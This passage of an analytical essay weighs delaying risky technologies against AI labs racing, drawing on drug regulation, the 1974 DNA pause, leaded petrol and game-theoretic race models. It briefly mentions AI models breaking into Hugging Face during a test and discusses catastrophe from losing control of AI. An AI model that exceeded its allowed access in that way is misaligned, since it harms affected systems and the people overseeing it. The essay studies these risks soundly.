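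This estimate left out safety. Peltzman considered it in a longer study and concluded that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor delayed any extraordinary advance. He wanted Congress to repeal the law.

The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of really important new drugs had stayed about the same. Peltzman's model could account for the earlier decline, but other critics suggested that researchers had used up the easiest discoveries. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, tested this by comparing the United States with Britain, where researchers faced the same scientific difficulties under looser rules. The cost of developing a new drug rose in both countries, but it rose more in the United States, where they estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled it. Peltzman therefore seems to have been right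 that the law reduced the supply of new drugs, but wrong to blame it for the whole decline. Several senators' staff also doubted his method's assumption that doctors can tell within a few years which drugs work.

The heart drug practolol shows how hard it is to judge a delay while it is happening. When senators challenged Peltzman in 1973 to name a valuable drug that Americans lacked, he mentioned practolol, which British doctors had been using since 1970. A large trial later found that it reduced deaths among people recovering from heart attacks. But by 1974 British doctors were reporting damage to patients' eyes, skin and hearing and, in rare cases, blocked intestines. According to Hansard (1976), the record of the British Parliament, the drug was then available only to hospital patients, for short treatments when no alternative was suitable. In *Testing times*, Abraham and Davis (2006)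 argue that British regulators knowingly accepted uncertainty about the safety of new drugs but then wanted certainty before withdrawing one.

The FDA could be too slow. It approved no new drugs for the heart and circulation between 1968 and 1972, largely because one suspicious official could block them. After the pharmacologist William Wardell listed useful drugs that were available in Britain but not in the United States, the FDA admitted that the delay was real and approvals sped up. Its commissioner said he could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, but hearings into approvals were too frequent to count. Officials who wanted to avoid scrutiny therefore had good reason to refuse approval. Grace gives a worse example, the FDA's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year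 worldwide.

Haste has also done harm. The Los Angeles Times (2000) examined seven drugs that the FDA had approved during a period of faster reviews and that later left the market. Doctors and others had reported them as suspected causes of 1,002 deaths. These reports don't prove that the drugs were to blame, and many deaths go unreported. None of the seven drugs was needed to save lives, and one was for heartburn. Some extra risk might be worth accepting to review a heart drug faster, but it is hard to see why these drugs needed to be rushed.

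### The biologists who stopped for seven months

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Some of them worried that a colleague might put genes from a cancer-causing virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other prominent scientists published a letter asking researchers around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, all of them complied.

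The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 people attended and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the danger, with sealed laboratories for the riskier experiments and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits. The voluntary pause had lasted about seven months. Formal American rules followed in June 1976, and regulators relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

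Several things made the pause easier than it would be for most technologies. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and many of the researchers knew one another. The National Institutes of Health funded most of the research in the United States and could refuse money to anyone who broke the rules. No company was about to sell a product, and Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, began only in 1976. The scientists stopped only two kinds of experiment, and the planned meeting gave the pause a natural end.

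Nobody knows whether the pause prevented any harm. James Watson, who signed the letter, later regretted signing it, and many biologists now think the original fears were exaggerated. But in 1974 the scientists didn't know how serious the risks were, and finding out more was worth a seven-month delay.

### Lead and the ozone layer

Sales of leaded petrol were also paused, with a much worse result. Oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1923 to make engines run better. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after breathing its fumes, and several doctors warned that exhaust would slowly poison the public. The manufacturers suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee spent about seven months examining garage workers and drivers. The committee found no good reason for a ban and recommended further study. Sales resumed in 1926, and the industry paid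 for most of the research over the next four decades.

Lead damages children's brains at levels that don't make anyone visibly ill, so a short study of working men was very unlikely to detect the main harm. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for ordinary cars in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in 2021. The lead committee's investigation took about as long as the biologists' pause, but its reassuring result was used to justify another half-century of exposure.

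Governments reacted faster to CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Thirteen years later, countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit production. By then a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the substitutes too. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that refused to join, so a company could gain little by moving there.

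### Counting the false alarms

Lead is one of the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a large collection of histories about hazards. In every case in the first volume, from 2001, people had ignored a warning. The editors had asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake, in which governments acted against a danger that turned out not to exist, but received none they thought suitable.

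In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, but agreed about only four: saccharin, food irradiation, a disease of American maize, and the swine flu scare of 1976. In about a third of the 88, the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the others were alarms that had led to no regulation, or cases where reducing one risk had increased another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions where they are warranted.

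Four false alarms out of 88 is less impressive than it looks. The study counted a case as a false alarm only if there was at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk didn't exist, and scientists can rarely be that sure something is harmless. It also would not count a rule against a real but tiny risk, even if the rule blocked large benefits. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books by critics of regulation, so nobody knows what share they make up of all the precautions governments have taken.

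The choice of cases in the first volume is a bigger problem. A collection of ignored warnings can show that ignoring them is sometimes disastrous, but not how often warnings are right. Someone could just as easily fill a book with useful drugs that arrived late, and it would still leave out the drugs that companies never developed.

The swine flu case is also an odd example of excessive caution, because the precaution was harmful as a result of being rushed. The American government feared an epidemic and hurried out a vaccination campaign that led to some deaths, and the epidemic never came.

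### Which of these conditions does AI share?

Grace lists other technologies that people have held back despite their apparent value, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power. The list is good evidence that people don't always build whatever they can. But a country that cloned people would wait decades for any advantage, while a lab that releases a better AI model can win customers the same week. The commercial stakes in AI are much closer to those of leaded petrol than to those of genetic engineering in 1974.

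AI, like the biology, has few leading developers, because training the most capable models takes so much money and computing power. Many researchers at these companies have worked together, but the companies compete across borders and no single funder can cut them all off. The biologists could also name the two experiments that worried them. AI labs can single out some dangers, for example by keeping a model from helping with virus research, but the general training that makes a model more useful may also make it more dangerous.

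Holding back a technology does less harm when people have a substitute. Drivers could switch to unleaded petrol, and refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals. If a lab delays its next model, customers still have the current one, so they lose much less than a heart patient does when the only treatment is delayed. They lose more if they need something only the new model can do.

Strict rules have side effects that would probably carry over to AI. As drug development became more expensive, Grabowski and Vernon found, the number of companies introducing new drugs fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71. The four largest companies' share of new-drug sales doubled to 49%. American companies also moved early testing abroad, and by 1974 they were doing about half of it there first. Expensive safety requirements could similarly leave AI to the largest labs, or push some of the work to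 other countries. Having fewer labs might make it easier to agree to slow down, but it would also concentrate power.

Drug regulators eventually had to choose between approving a drug for everyone and blocking it. Wardell proposed a middle course, in which hospitals equipped to monitor a new drug would get it first. Waymo similarly starts its service in some cities before others. Either approach would suit an AI model, as long as it is not open-weight.

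The cases also differ in how quickly people could see the harm and connect it to a cause. Investigators knew within days which car had killed Elaine Herzberg, but children had been breathing lead for decades before most governments acted. The break-in at Hugging Face was like the car crash, while a gradual effect of chatbots on teenagers would be more like the lead exposure. A few months of testing could be as misleading about gradual harms as the lead committee's study was.

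RAND's argument for early release assumes that a company can learn from a mistake while most of the people it might have harmed are still safe. That is true of self-driving cars but not of the worst AI risks. A faulty self-driving car kills a few people at a time, and the company can take its whole fleet off the road the same evening, as Cruise did.

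## If rivals go ahead anyway, does one company's restraint achieve anything?

Cruise could take its own cars off the road, but not Waymo's. An AI lab can likewise stop only its own work, and many people in the industry conclude from this that a lab has no real choice about how fast it moves.

The argument for joining the race is most persuasive when the people making it accept that the race is a mistake. Suppose a lab's managers think everyone, including themselves, would be better off if nobody were racing. If a rival causes a catastrophe, they will suffer from it whether or not they took part. Dropping out would lose them a chance at the prize, and any say in how the technology turns out, without making them safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows how a whole industry can end up in this position. In its model, once there are enough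 firms, all of them race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains their reasoning in a summary from the University of Chicago Harris School (2026): "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This would explain why the heads of AI labs ask for regulation while spending billions on development. They may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and believe they can't act alone. But the argument depends on the claim that one lab's restraint doesn't change the danger, and economists' models of AI races give conflicting results on that.

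### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Suppose a country loses 1 point by building them but can then take 2 points from a country that has none. Both countries score 0 if neither builds, and −1 if both do, because neither can take anything from the other. If only one builds, it scores +1 and its rival scores −2. Each country therefore scores higher by building, whether or not the other does, so both build and end up with −1 instead of 0.

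The post then adds a chance that the winner loses control of its AI and both sides suffer a catastrophe. Some invented figures show the effect. Say that winning is worth 10 to a lab, losing is worth −10 and a catastrophe is worth −90, and that if both labs build, they are equally likely to win. A lab can then expect these scores:

| Risk of catastrophe | The lab's choice | If its rival waits | If its rival builds |
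|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Wait | 0 | −14 |
| 5% | Build | 5 | −4.5 |
| 20% | Wait | 0 | −26 |
| 20% | Build | −10 | −18 |

At a 5% risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a lab does best by copying its rival. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. One game turns into the other when the risk reaches

$$q^*=\frac{W}{W+D},$$

where $W$ is the value of winning and $D$ is the size of the loss from a catastrophe. Here that is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, because a lab that builds while its rival waits cannot lose.

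The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argues that mutual deterrence could work for AI only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". By this formula, the threshold is 50% only for someone who thinks winning would be as good as a catastrophe would be bad. A commenter points out that some people might think so, if they expect the technology to save them from dying of old age.

A stag hunt can still end badly. If a lab is sure its rivals will build, it should build too, unless doom is certain. But it can no longer say that it would have to build no matter what its rivals did. It needs evidence that they will go ahead, and the labs can influence one another's beliefs about that. Grace reached a similar conclusion in 2022, using a game with a 50% risk.

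The two sides may also disagree about the risk. With these figures, a lab that puts the risk at 2% should build even if it is certain its rival will wait. A more worried rival that knows this has good reason to expect a race.

### The first model of an AI race

Formal work on the subject began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of precautions, $s$, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is its ability minus $s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

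Suppose a team doesn't know how able it or its rivals are. If it reduces its precautions by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by $\mu$, which measures how much ability matters in the race. But it might have won anyway, with probability $1/n$ if there are $n$ teams, and in that case it has only made disaster more likely. The two effects balance when

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

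or at full precautions if the formula gives more than 1. The remaining term, $e$, is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, full enmity and $\mu$ equal to 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both take full precautions and the danger disappears. Labs that are convinced only they can be trusted with the technology therefore make the race more dangerous, even if each is sincere.

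The formula also applies when only one team shows restraint. Suppose one of the two teams takes full precautions while the other still takes half. The careful team wins only one time in eight, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 44%. If it takes 80% of the possible precautions instead, it wins about one time in four, and the chance of disaster falls to 43%. Extra care can therefore do less good if it makes the team win too rarely. But in this example even full precautions reduce the risk somewhat, provided the rival doesn't respond by taking fewer.

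Armstrong and colleagues also found that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's abilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later modelling paper, finds that this knowledge can either raise or lower the risk, since teams that discover they are far apart in ability compete less.

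### What a racing lab gains from one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI labs. It models three labs during a period of very rapid progress, which starts with AI that can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Spending more lets a lab finish sooner but gives safety researchers less time to learn.

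Gan asks when a lab would accept one more month of delay, assuming that a catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a valuable business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership.

If all $N$ labs take a month longer, the total danger falls by some amount $V$. If each lab produces an equal share of the danger, the benefit of one lab's delay is only $V/N$.

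Delay also hurts the lab in two ways. The lab receives everything a month later, which lowers the value by the monthly discount rate, $r$. It is also less likely to win the prize, which lowers the value by $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the market rewards an early finish and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

The lab accepts the month if the benefit is at least as large as the two losses. Multiplying both sides by $N$ gives the hurdle that $V$ has to clear:

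$$V\ \ge\ Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Under a common rule, all the labs delay together, so the danger falls by the whole of $V$. One of them still wins the prize, and nobody's chances change. Only the discount rate is left, and the hurdle is

$$V\ \ge\ r.$$

Gan assumes three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a prize worth half of what is at stake, and a $\kappa$ of 0.075, which means that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The monthly hurdle for racing labs is then (3 × 0.25%) + (0.075 × 2 × 0.5) = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. Both hurdles are measured in cumulative hazard, which adds up danger over time and is 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Racing labs would therefore reject a month of delay even if it were 30 times as useful as a common rule requires.

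| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no reward for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A lab that spends 0.06% of its computing power on capability research has almost stopped doing it. The lab still finishes because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which would give it nearly 3,000 times as much after 69 months. That is a very generous assumption about labs whose models would barely be improving. The last row of the table is closer to what a government might attempt, and it removes less than half of the danger.

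Competition for the prize and indifference to other people's losses reinforce each other. In Gan's model, removing only the prize for speed lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Keeping the prize but making each lab count all the danger from its own research lowers it to 33%. The prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the prize and the indifference can be removed.

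### One lab slows down

Gan then has one lab cut its capability research to 0.06% while the other two respond as they like. They cut theirs too, from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves, and Gan concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less.

An 18-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe is very large for one lab to achieve. By Gan's formulas, about 14 of those points come from the lab no longer adding its own share of the danger, and only about 4 from its rivals slowing down. But by holding back, the lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%.

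Milder restraint offers a much better trade-off. If the lab cuts capability research to 10%, its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about a fifth, but everyone's chance of getting through the period safely rises from 25% to 32%. These effects nearly cancel out for the lab, so it has no selfish reason to slow down, but it could do so substantially and end up only slightly worse off. "No choice" is therefore too strong, at least if the danger is anywhere near as great as Gan assumes and the lab can stay in business meanwhile. Gan's model leaves out revenue during the race and the possibility that investors might refuse to fund a lab in third place.

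Rivals also might not slow down at all. In Gan's model, they respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large enough and speeding up if it is small, and the chosen figures lie exactly on the boundary between the two cases. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. According to the University of Chicago Harris School, they find that when one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. The commitment has to be credible because rivals gain nothing from trusting a promise that the firm will break once it falls behind.

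Adding labs makes the race worse. In Gan's model, the hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts money from safety to speed. This is a problem for anyone who founds a lab so that the race includes a careful one, because the new lab is also another competitor for the others to beat.

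Gan's most surprising result is that if every lab published its research findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. No lab could get ahead by doing more research, so the prize would no longer be a reason to hurry. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab, so none could ignore the extra danger. Gan admits that real labs would publish late, keep some work private and help foreign rivals. The result also covers only the danger of losing control of AI, not what criminals or terrorists might do with the published methods.

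### How far to trust the numbers

Gan takes both the 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose judgments Gan also uses in the single-lab model. Gan also assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, and chooses $\kappa$ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the reward for speed would have to be for labs to race this fast, but not that competition makes them do so. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that at least 73% of one frontier lab's spending on computing in 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, so the assumption of half may be too low.

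If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If the chance is below roughly 12%, no value of $\kappa$ can reproduce the assumed race, because the discount rate and the labs' disregard for others' losses would already make them go faster than assumed. In surveys, the typical AI researcher puts the chance at 5–10%. Gan argues that it should be higher for a full-speed race than for AI in general, but many researchers may still think it is too low for this version of the model to apply. The calibration also fails if the period of rapid progress is shorter than about 13 months.

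The labs in the model pursue only their own survival and profit. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, what customers gain from better AI, which would favour speed, and what a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the labs, which would favour caution. As in Gan's single-lab model, delay helps only if safety researchers keep learning. If they learned nothing, even a common rule would not slow the labs down.

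### Does each lab add to the danger?

Restraint works in Gan's model because each of the three labs contributes a third of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the danger depends instead on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of what people know how to make safe. If two firms are level and only one stops, the other keeps advancing, and the danger is the same as if neither had stopped. Only a firm in the lead can reduce the danger by slowing down, and only until its rival catches up.

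Each assumption holds for some harms. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the danger came from OpenAI's own test, regardless of how careful other labs were. If every lab runs risky experiments, the world becomes safer when one of them stops. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model, so a company protects nobody by withholding its model if a rival sells an equally capable one with weaker safeguards.

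Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems to favour the "no choice" argument, but their conclusion is more complicated. Each firm can change speed at any time and see what the other has done. Knowledge of how to make AI safe improves at a steady rate $g$, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profits rise with its own progress at rate $\alpha$ and fall with its rival's at rate $\beta$, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh then summarise the danger of racing in a single number, $\lambda$, and find three cases:

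- If $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms race, and a safe pace cannot last.
- If $\lambda$ is between that value and $(1-g)\alpha$, they may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, racing at all times is no longer a stable strategy, but keeping to a safe pace is.

For example, if $g$ is one half, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In the first case, both firms earn more when both race than when both keep to a safe pace, so neither wants the race to stop. The second case resembles a stag hunt. In the third, the leading firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, because a disaster would end its own profits too. These results hold even if the firms care only about themselves. Firms that gave some weight to the harm a disaster would do to the public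 would find it easier to slow down.

When the risk is low, the firms race because it is more profitable, not because they are forced to. The public may still be worse off, since the model includes only the firms' profits. At medium risk, the "no choice" argument can be self-fulfilling, since a firm that expects a race has good reason to race. Even then, a firm may lose little by trying restraint. In one example from this range, with $\lambda$ at 0.9, a firm with a slight lead slows to a safe pace until its rival, which races throughout, catches up. The firm then races again, and its long-run payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start.

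Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms agree about the danger, which real labs may not. In their main model, they also assume that each firm can see the other's progress. When firms can hide new capabilities until release, one that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds, and a safe pace becomes harder to maintain at medium risk. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safer, but the teams in their model choose their precautions only once and so cannot respond to one another. If labs can respond, they need to see what their rivals are doing. Since labs use new models internally before releasing them, each may know less about its rivals than it needs to.

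### "If I don't, someone else will"

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work but says someone else will do it anyway. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* describes how British politicians have defended arms sales to oppressive governments in much the same way. Glover takes the argument seriously because he thinks anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to answer.

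Glover argues, in part, that people overlook small contributions to a large harm. He imagines 100 bandits who raid a village of 100 people. Each villager has a bowl of 100 beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice losing a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the whole village goes without lunch. Glover thinks each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. He contrasts this with an election, where one more vote for a candidate who is already winning has no effect on the result. Gan's labs are like the bandits, while Fudenberg and Koh's level firms are more like the voters.

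The scientist's argument also assumes that only one person can fill the job and that the next candidate would do the same work at the same time. A lab that slows down doesn't leave a vacancy like this. Its rivals were already building their own models, so its model would add to theirs. If they are six months behind, they will reach the same abilities six months later, and software companies could use that time to repair flaws. The rivals' models may also be less capable or reach fewer people. The argument is much stronger where rivals already sell an equally good model.

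A refusal can also change what others do. Glover points out that a scientist who turns the job down on principle makes the work slightly less respectable, rather than lending it prestige by taking part, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He admits that an obscure scientist with a family to support may have too little influence for this to matter, unlike someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. A frontier lab's position is much closer to Russell's, since its rivals, employees and governments all watch what it does.

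Small effects can grow if people copy one another. For example, when a political party loses votes, more of its supporters give up on it. Glover calls this kind of process a spiral. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that races can work this way. Players were much more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, while their own previous choice made little difference. Playing a simple game is very different from running a company worth billions, but the result suggests that both restraint and recklessness could spread.

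Grace doubts that the pressure to build is as strong as people assume. Grace cites technologies that people have deliberately held back, and also penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, when bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. This shows that valuable inventions can go undeveloped for a long time. It is weaker evidence about AI, because several rich companies are already working to develop it.

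Grace also gives an example in which a selfish player should not race even though its opponent is racing as hard as it can. In the example, AI built without any safety work has a 7% chance of killing everyone and a further 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with a mediocre future. If the player puts everything into safety, it gives up its even chance of winning, but its opponent can use half of what it learns. This is still the player's best choice, because it would rather lose to a fairly safe AI than have an even chance of winning with an unsafe one. The example depends on the opponent being able and willing to use the player's safety research. If the opponent used none of it, the player would give up its chance of winning without making the opponent's AI any safer.

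### What a careful leader can do

The usual reply is that a careful lab does more good by staying in front. It can study the most dangerous models before anyone else has them, and show that strong safeguards don't ruin a product. Governments and rivals may pay more attention to a leader than to a company that has dropped out. In Grace's example the safest player is certain to lose the race, and in practice a lab with no advanced models might have little safety research to share.

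In Gan's model, labs respond to better safety research by going faster. If the research becomes 25% more productive and labs keep the same speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. Because the labs speed up, it falls only to 66%. If every lab raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance is still 54%. Safety research remains well worth doing, but it doesn't replace a slower pace, and a lab that does it to justify going faster may lose part of the benefit.

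Being in front helps most if the leader sometimes uses its lead to slow down. In Gan's model, a lab one year ahead of two equally placed rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize. Using three months of that lead for extra testing lowers the chance to about 50%, a modest sacrifice for a lab that says it wants the lead for safety's sake. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a significant lead fits this reasoning, but the promise has no effect while a competitor is close behind.

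A leader's influence also depends on what others see it do. If rivals copy its behaviour, a careful lab that releases models as fast as everyone else mainly teaches them to keep up. It may still persuade them to adopt particular safeguards, especially ones that are easy to implement, but it will have more trouble persuading them to slow down if it doesn't do so itself. Glover's scientist would be an unconvincing campaigner against chemical weapons for the same reason.

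### But what about China?

Many people accept that American labs could restrain one another but think this would only let China win. According to Semafor, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He worries that autocratic states will use AI for repression, and he supports restricting chip exports to China. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He wrote that falling months behind could mean losing the race permanently, and that a treaty would be unstable because either side could easily break out of it.

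The argument that slowing down helps China is stronger against a national slowdown than against restraint by one company. If other American labs would immediately take the place of the one that slowed down, the United States would keep its lead. One lab's pause helps China only if that lab is far ahead of the other American labs, or if they all follow its example.

The argument also depends on whether people can control powerful AI. If they can, it matters a great deal whether a democracy or a dictatorship has it first, but if they can't, the nationality of the company that builds it hardly matters. Grace asks whether another country's values would produce a much worse future if its AI did what its makers wanted. Someone living under an autocratic government might answer that they would. But this difference is worth racing for only if the race doesn't greatly reduce the chance that anyone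 stays in control. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, collects papers that consider whether the rapid race between the two countries is among the greatest risks.

China's leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control. The philosophy teacher notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned the danger in a speech, though it is hard to know how much that means. Grace points out that the Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies, even though a country that wanted a competitive advantage above all else might have encouraged his work. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries as well as to companies. If so, China would have a selfish reason to slow down when the risk is high enough, but each government would still need a way to see what the other was doing.

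How long the United States could slow down by itself depends on the size of its lead. If Chinese labs were six months behind and kept their present speed, American labs could together take three extra months and still be ahead. If the lead were only a few weeks, they could hardly slow down without losing it. An American slowdown might also slow Chinese labs, to the extent that they learn from American research and products. Outsiders can't measure the lead exactly, because public tests compare only released models, and labs in either country may have better unreleased ones.

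## How do a startup's finances push it to release early?

A company can run out of money, a risk that models of AI races mostly leave out. Its owners, investors and staff also gain or lose different amounts when a product comes out early. Rushing can look better to the people inside a company than it is for everyone else.

### Running out of money

A young startup usually spends more than it earns and covers the gap with money from investors. If it has $12 million and loses $1 million a month, its runway is twelve months. Raising the next round might take six of those months, and new investors will want to see a milestone first, such as a working product or a certain number of paying customers. The founders therefore have about six months to reach it, and three months of extra testing would take half that time.

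A startup can survive missing a milestone. The founders may be able to lay off some staff to make the money last, or sell shares at a lower price and keep a smaller part of the company. But investors may take the delay as a sign of trouble and refuse to invest more.

When a year's delay loses only 5% of a technology's value, even weak tests can justify the delay. But a startup with nine months of money would close before it had the results. The public would lose much less from the closure than the owners would, because another company could hire the staff or buy the technology, and customers would get something similar a little later.

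### Harm that a company cannot pay for

The owners of a company normally have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but not their houses or savings. The company itself can't pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is "judgment proof" if it doesn't have the money to pay damages a court could order. Such a company has no financial reason to distinguish a harm that would bankrupt it from one a hundred times larger. It therefore takes too little care and does too much that is dangerous. It also has little reason to buy full insurance, since it would be paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

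Suppose a startup can wait, which is worth 10 to its owners for certain and harms nobody, or rush, with these possible results:

| Result of rushing | Probability | Worth to the owners | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great success | 50% | 30 | 0 |
| Modest success | 45% | 5 | 0 |
| Disaster that ruins the company | 5% | 0 | 200 |

To the owners, rushing is worth

$$0.5\times30+0.45\times5+0.05\times0=17.25.$$

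Society also has to count the harm, so to society rushing is worth

$$17.25-0.05\times200=7.25.$$

The owners in the example do better by rushing, even though waiting would be better for society, because they keep the gains and escape most of the loss. They have this incentive without anyone misjudging the odds or ignoring the law.

If the owners also had to give up some amount $L$ after a disaster, rushing would be worth 17.25 − 0.05$L$ to them, which falls below 10 only when $L$ is more than 145. A startup with 40 to lose would therefore still rush, whether the harm to others was 200 or two million. A large company might wait because it has a valuable existing business to lose. So limited liability distorts small companies' decisions most, but it can distort any company's when the possible harm is big enough.

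The example leaves out the product's benefits to others. If releasing early were worth 3 more to customers and the public than releasing late, it would be better for society too.

### Investors who need a few enormous successes

Venture capital funds buy shares in many young companies and expect most to disappoint. The investment firm Correlation Ventures looked at more than 21,000 investments in American startups between 2004 and 2013. About 65% returned less than the investors had put in, and about 4% returned ten times as much or more. A fund depends on that 4%, so a company that grows steadily and safely to twice its size does little for the fund.

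A fund that owns 20 companies like the one in the example has holdings worth 200 if they all wait. If they all rush, the holdings are worth 345 on average, with the good results roughly making up for the bad ones. Rushing also creates about a 64% chance that at least one company causes a disaster. The expected harm to others is 200, more than the 145 the fund gains by rushing.

A founder, by contrast, has only one company, so she may well prefer to wait for a certain 10 rather than rush for an even chance of 5 or nothing. The legal scholars Brian Broughman and Matthew Wansley argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023) that investors overcome this reluctance with an implicit bargain. In return for the founder pursuing the riskier plan, they let her sell some shares early if the company grows, keep her in charge if it struggles, and give her a soft landing if it fails. Their account reverses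 the older view that venture capitalists mainly restrain reckless founders.

Elizabeth Pollman, another legal scholar, describes some of these soft landings in *Startup Failure* (2023). For example, a larger company may buy a failing startup mainly for its staff, and the founders can often try again with their reputations intact. Protecting founders in this way has the benefit of encouraging people to attempt difficult things, but it does nothing for outsiders whom the startup has harmed.

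Speed can also protect a company from regulators. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), by Jordan Barry and Elizabeth Pollman, studies companies such as Uber and Airbnb, whose business plans included changing the law. These companies expanded where the law was unclear or against them, until they had so many customers that officials found it hard to shut them down. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users has some of the same protection, whether or not it planned for this.

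The frontier labs only partly fit this pattern. Some of their biggest investors are technology companies rather than funds that make many small investments. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so when Anthropic grows, they gain from both the shares and the sales.

### Founders and staff with shares

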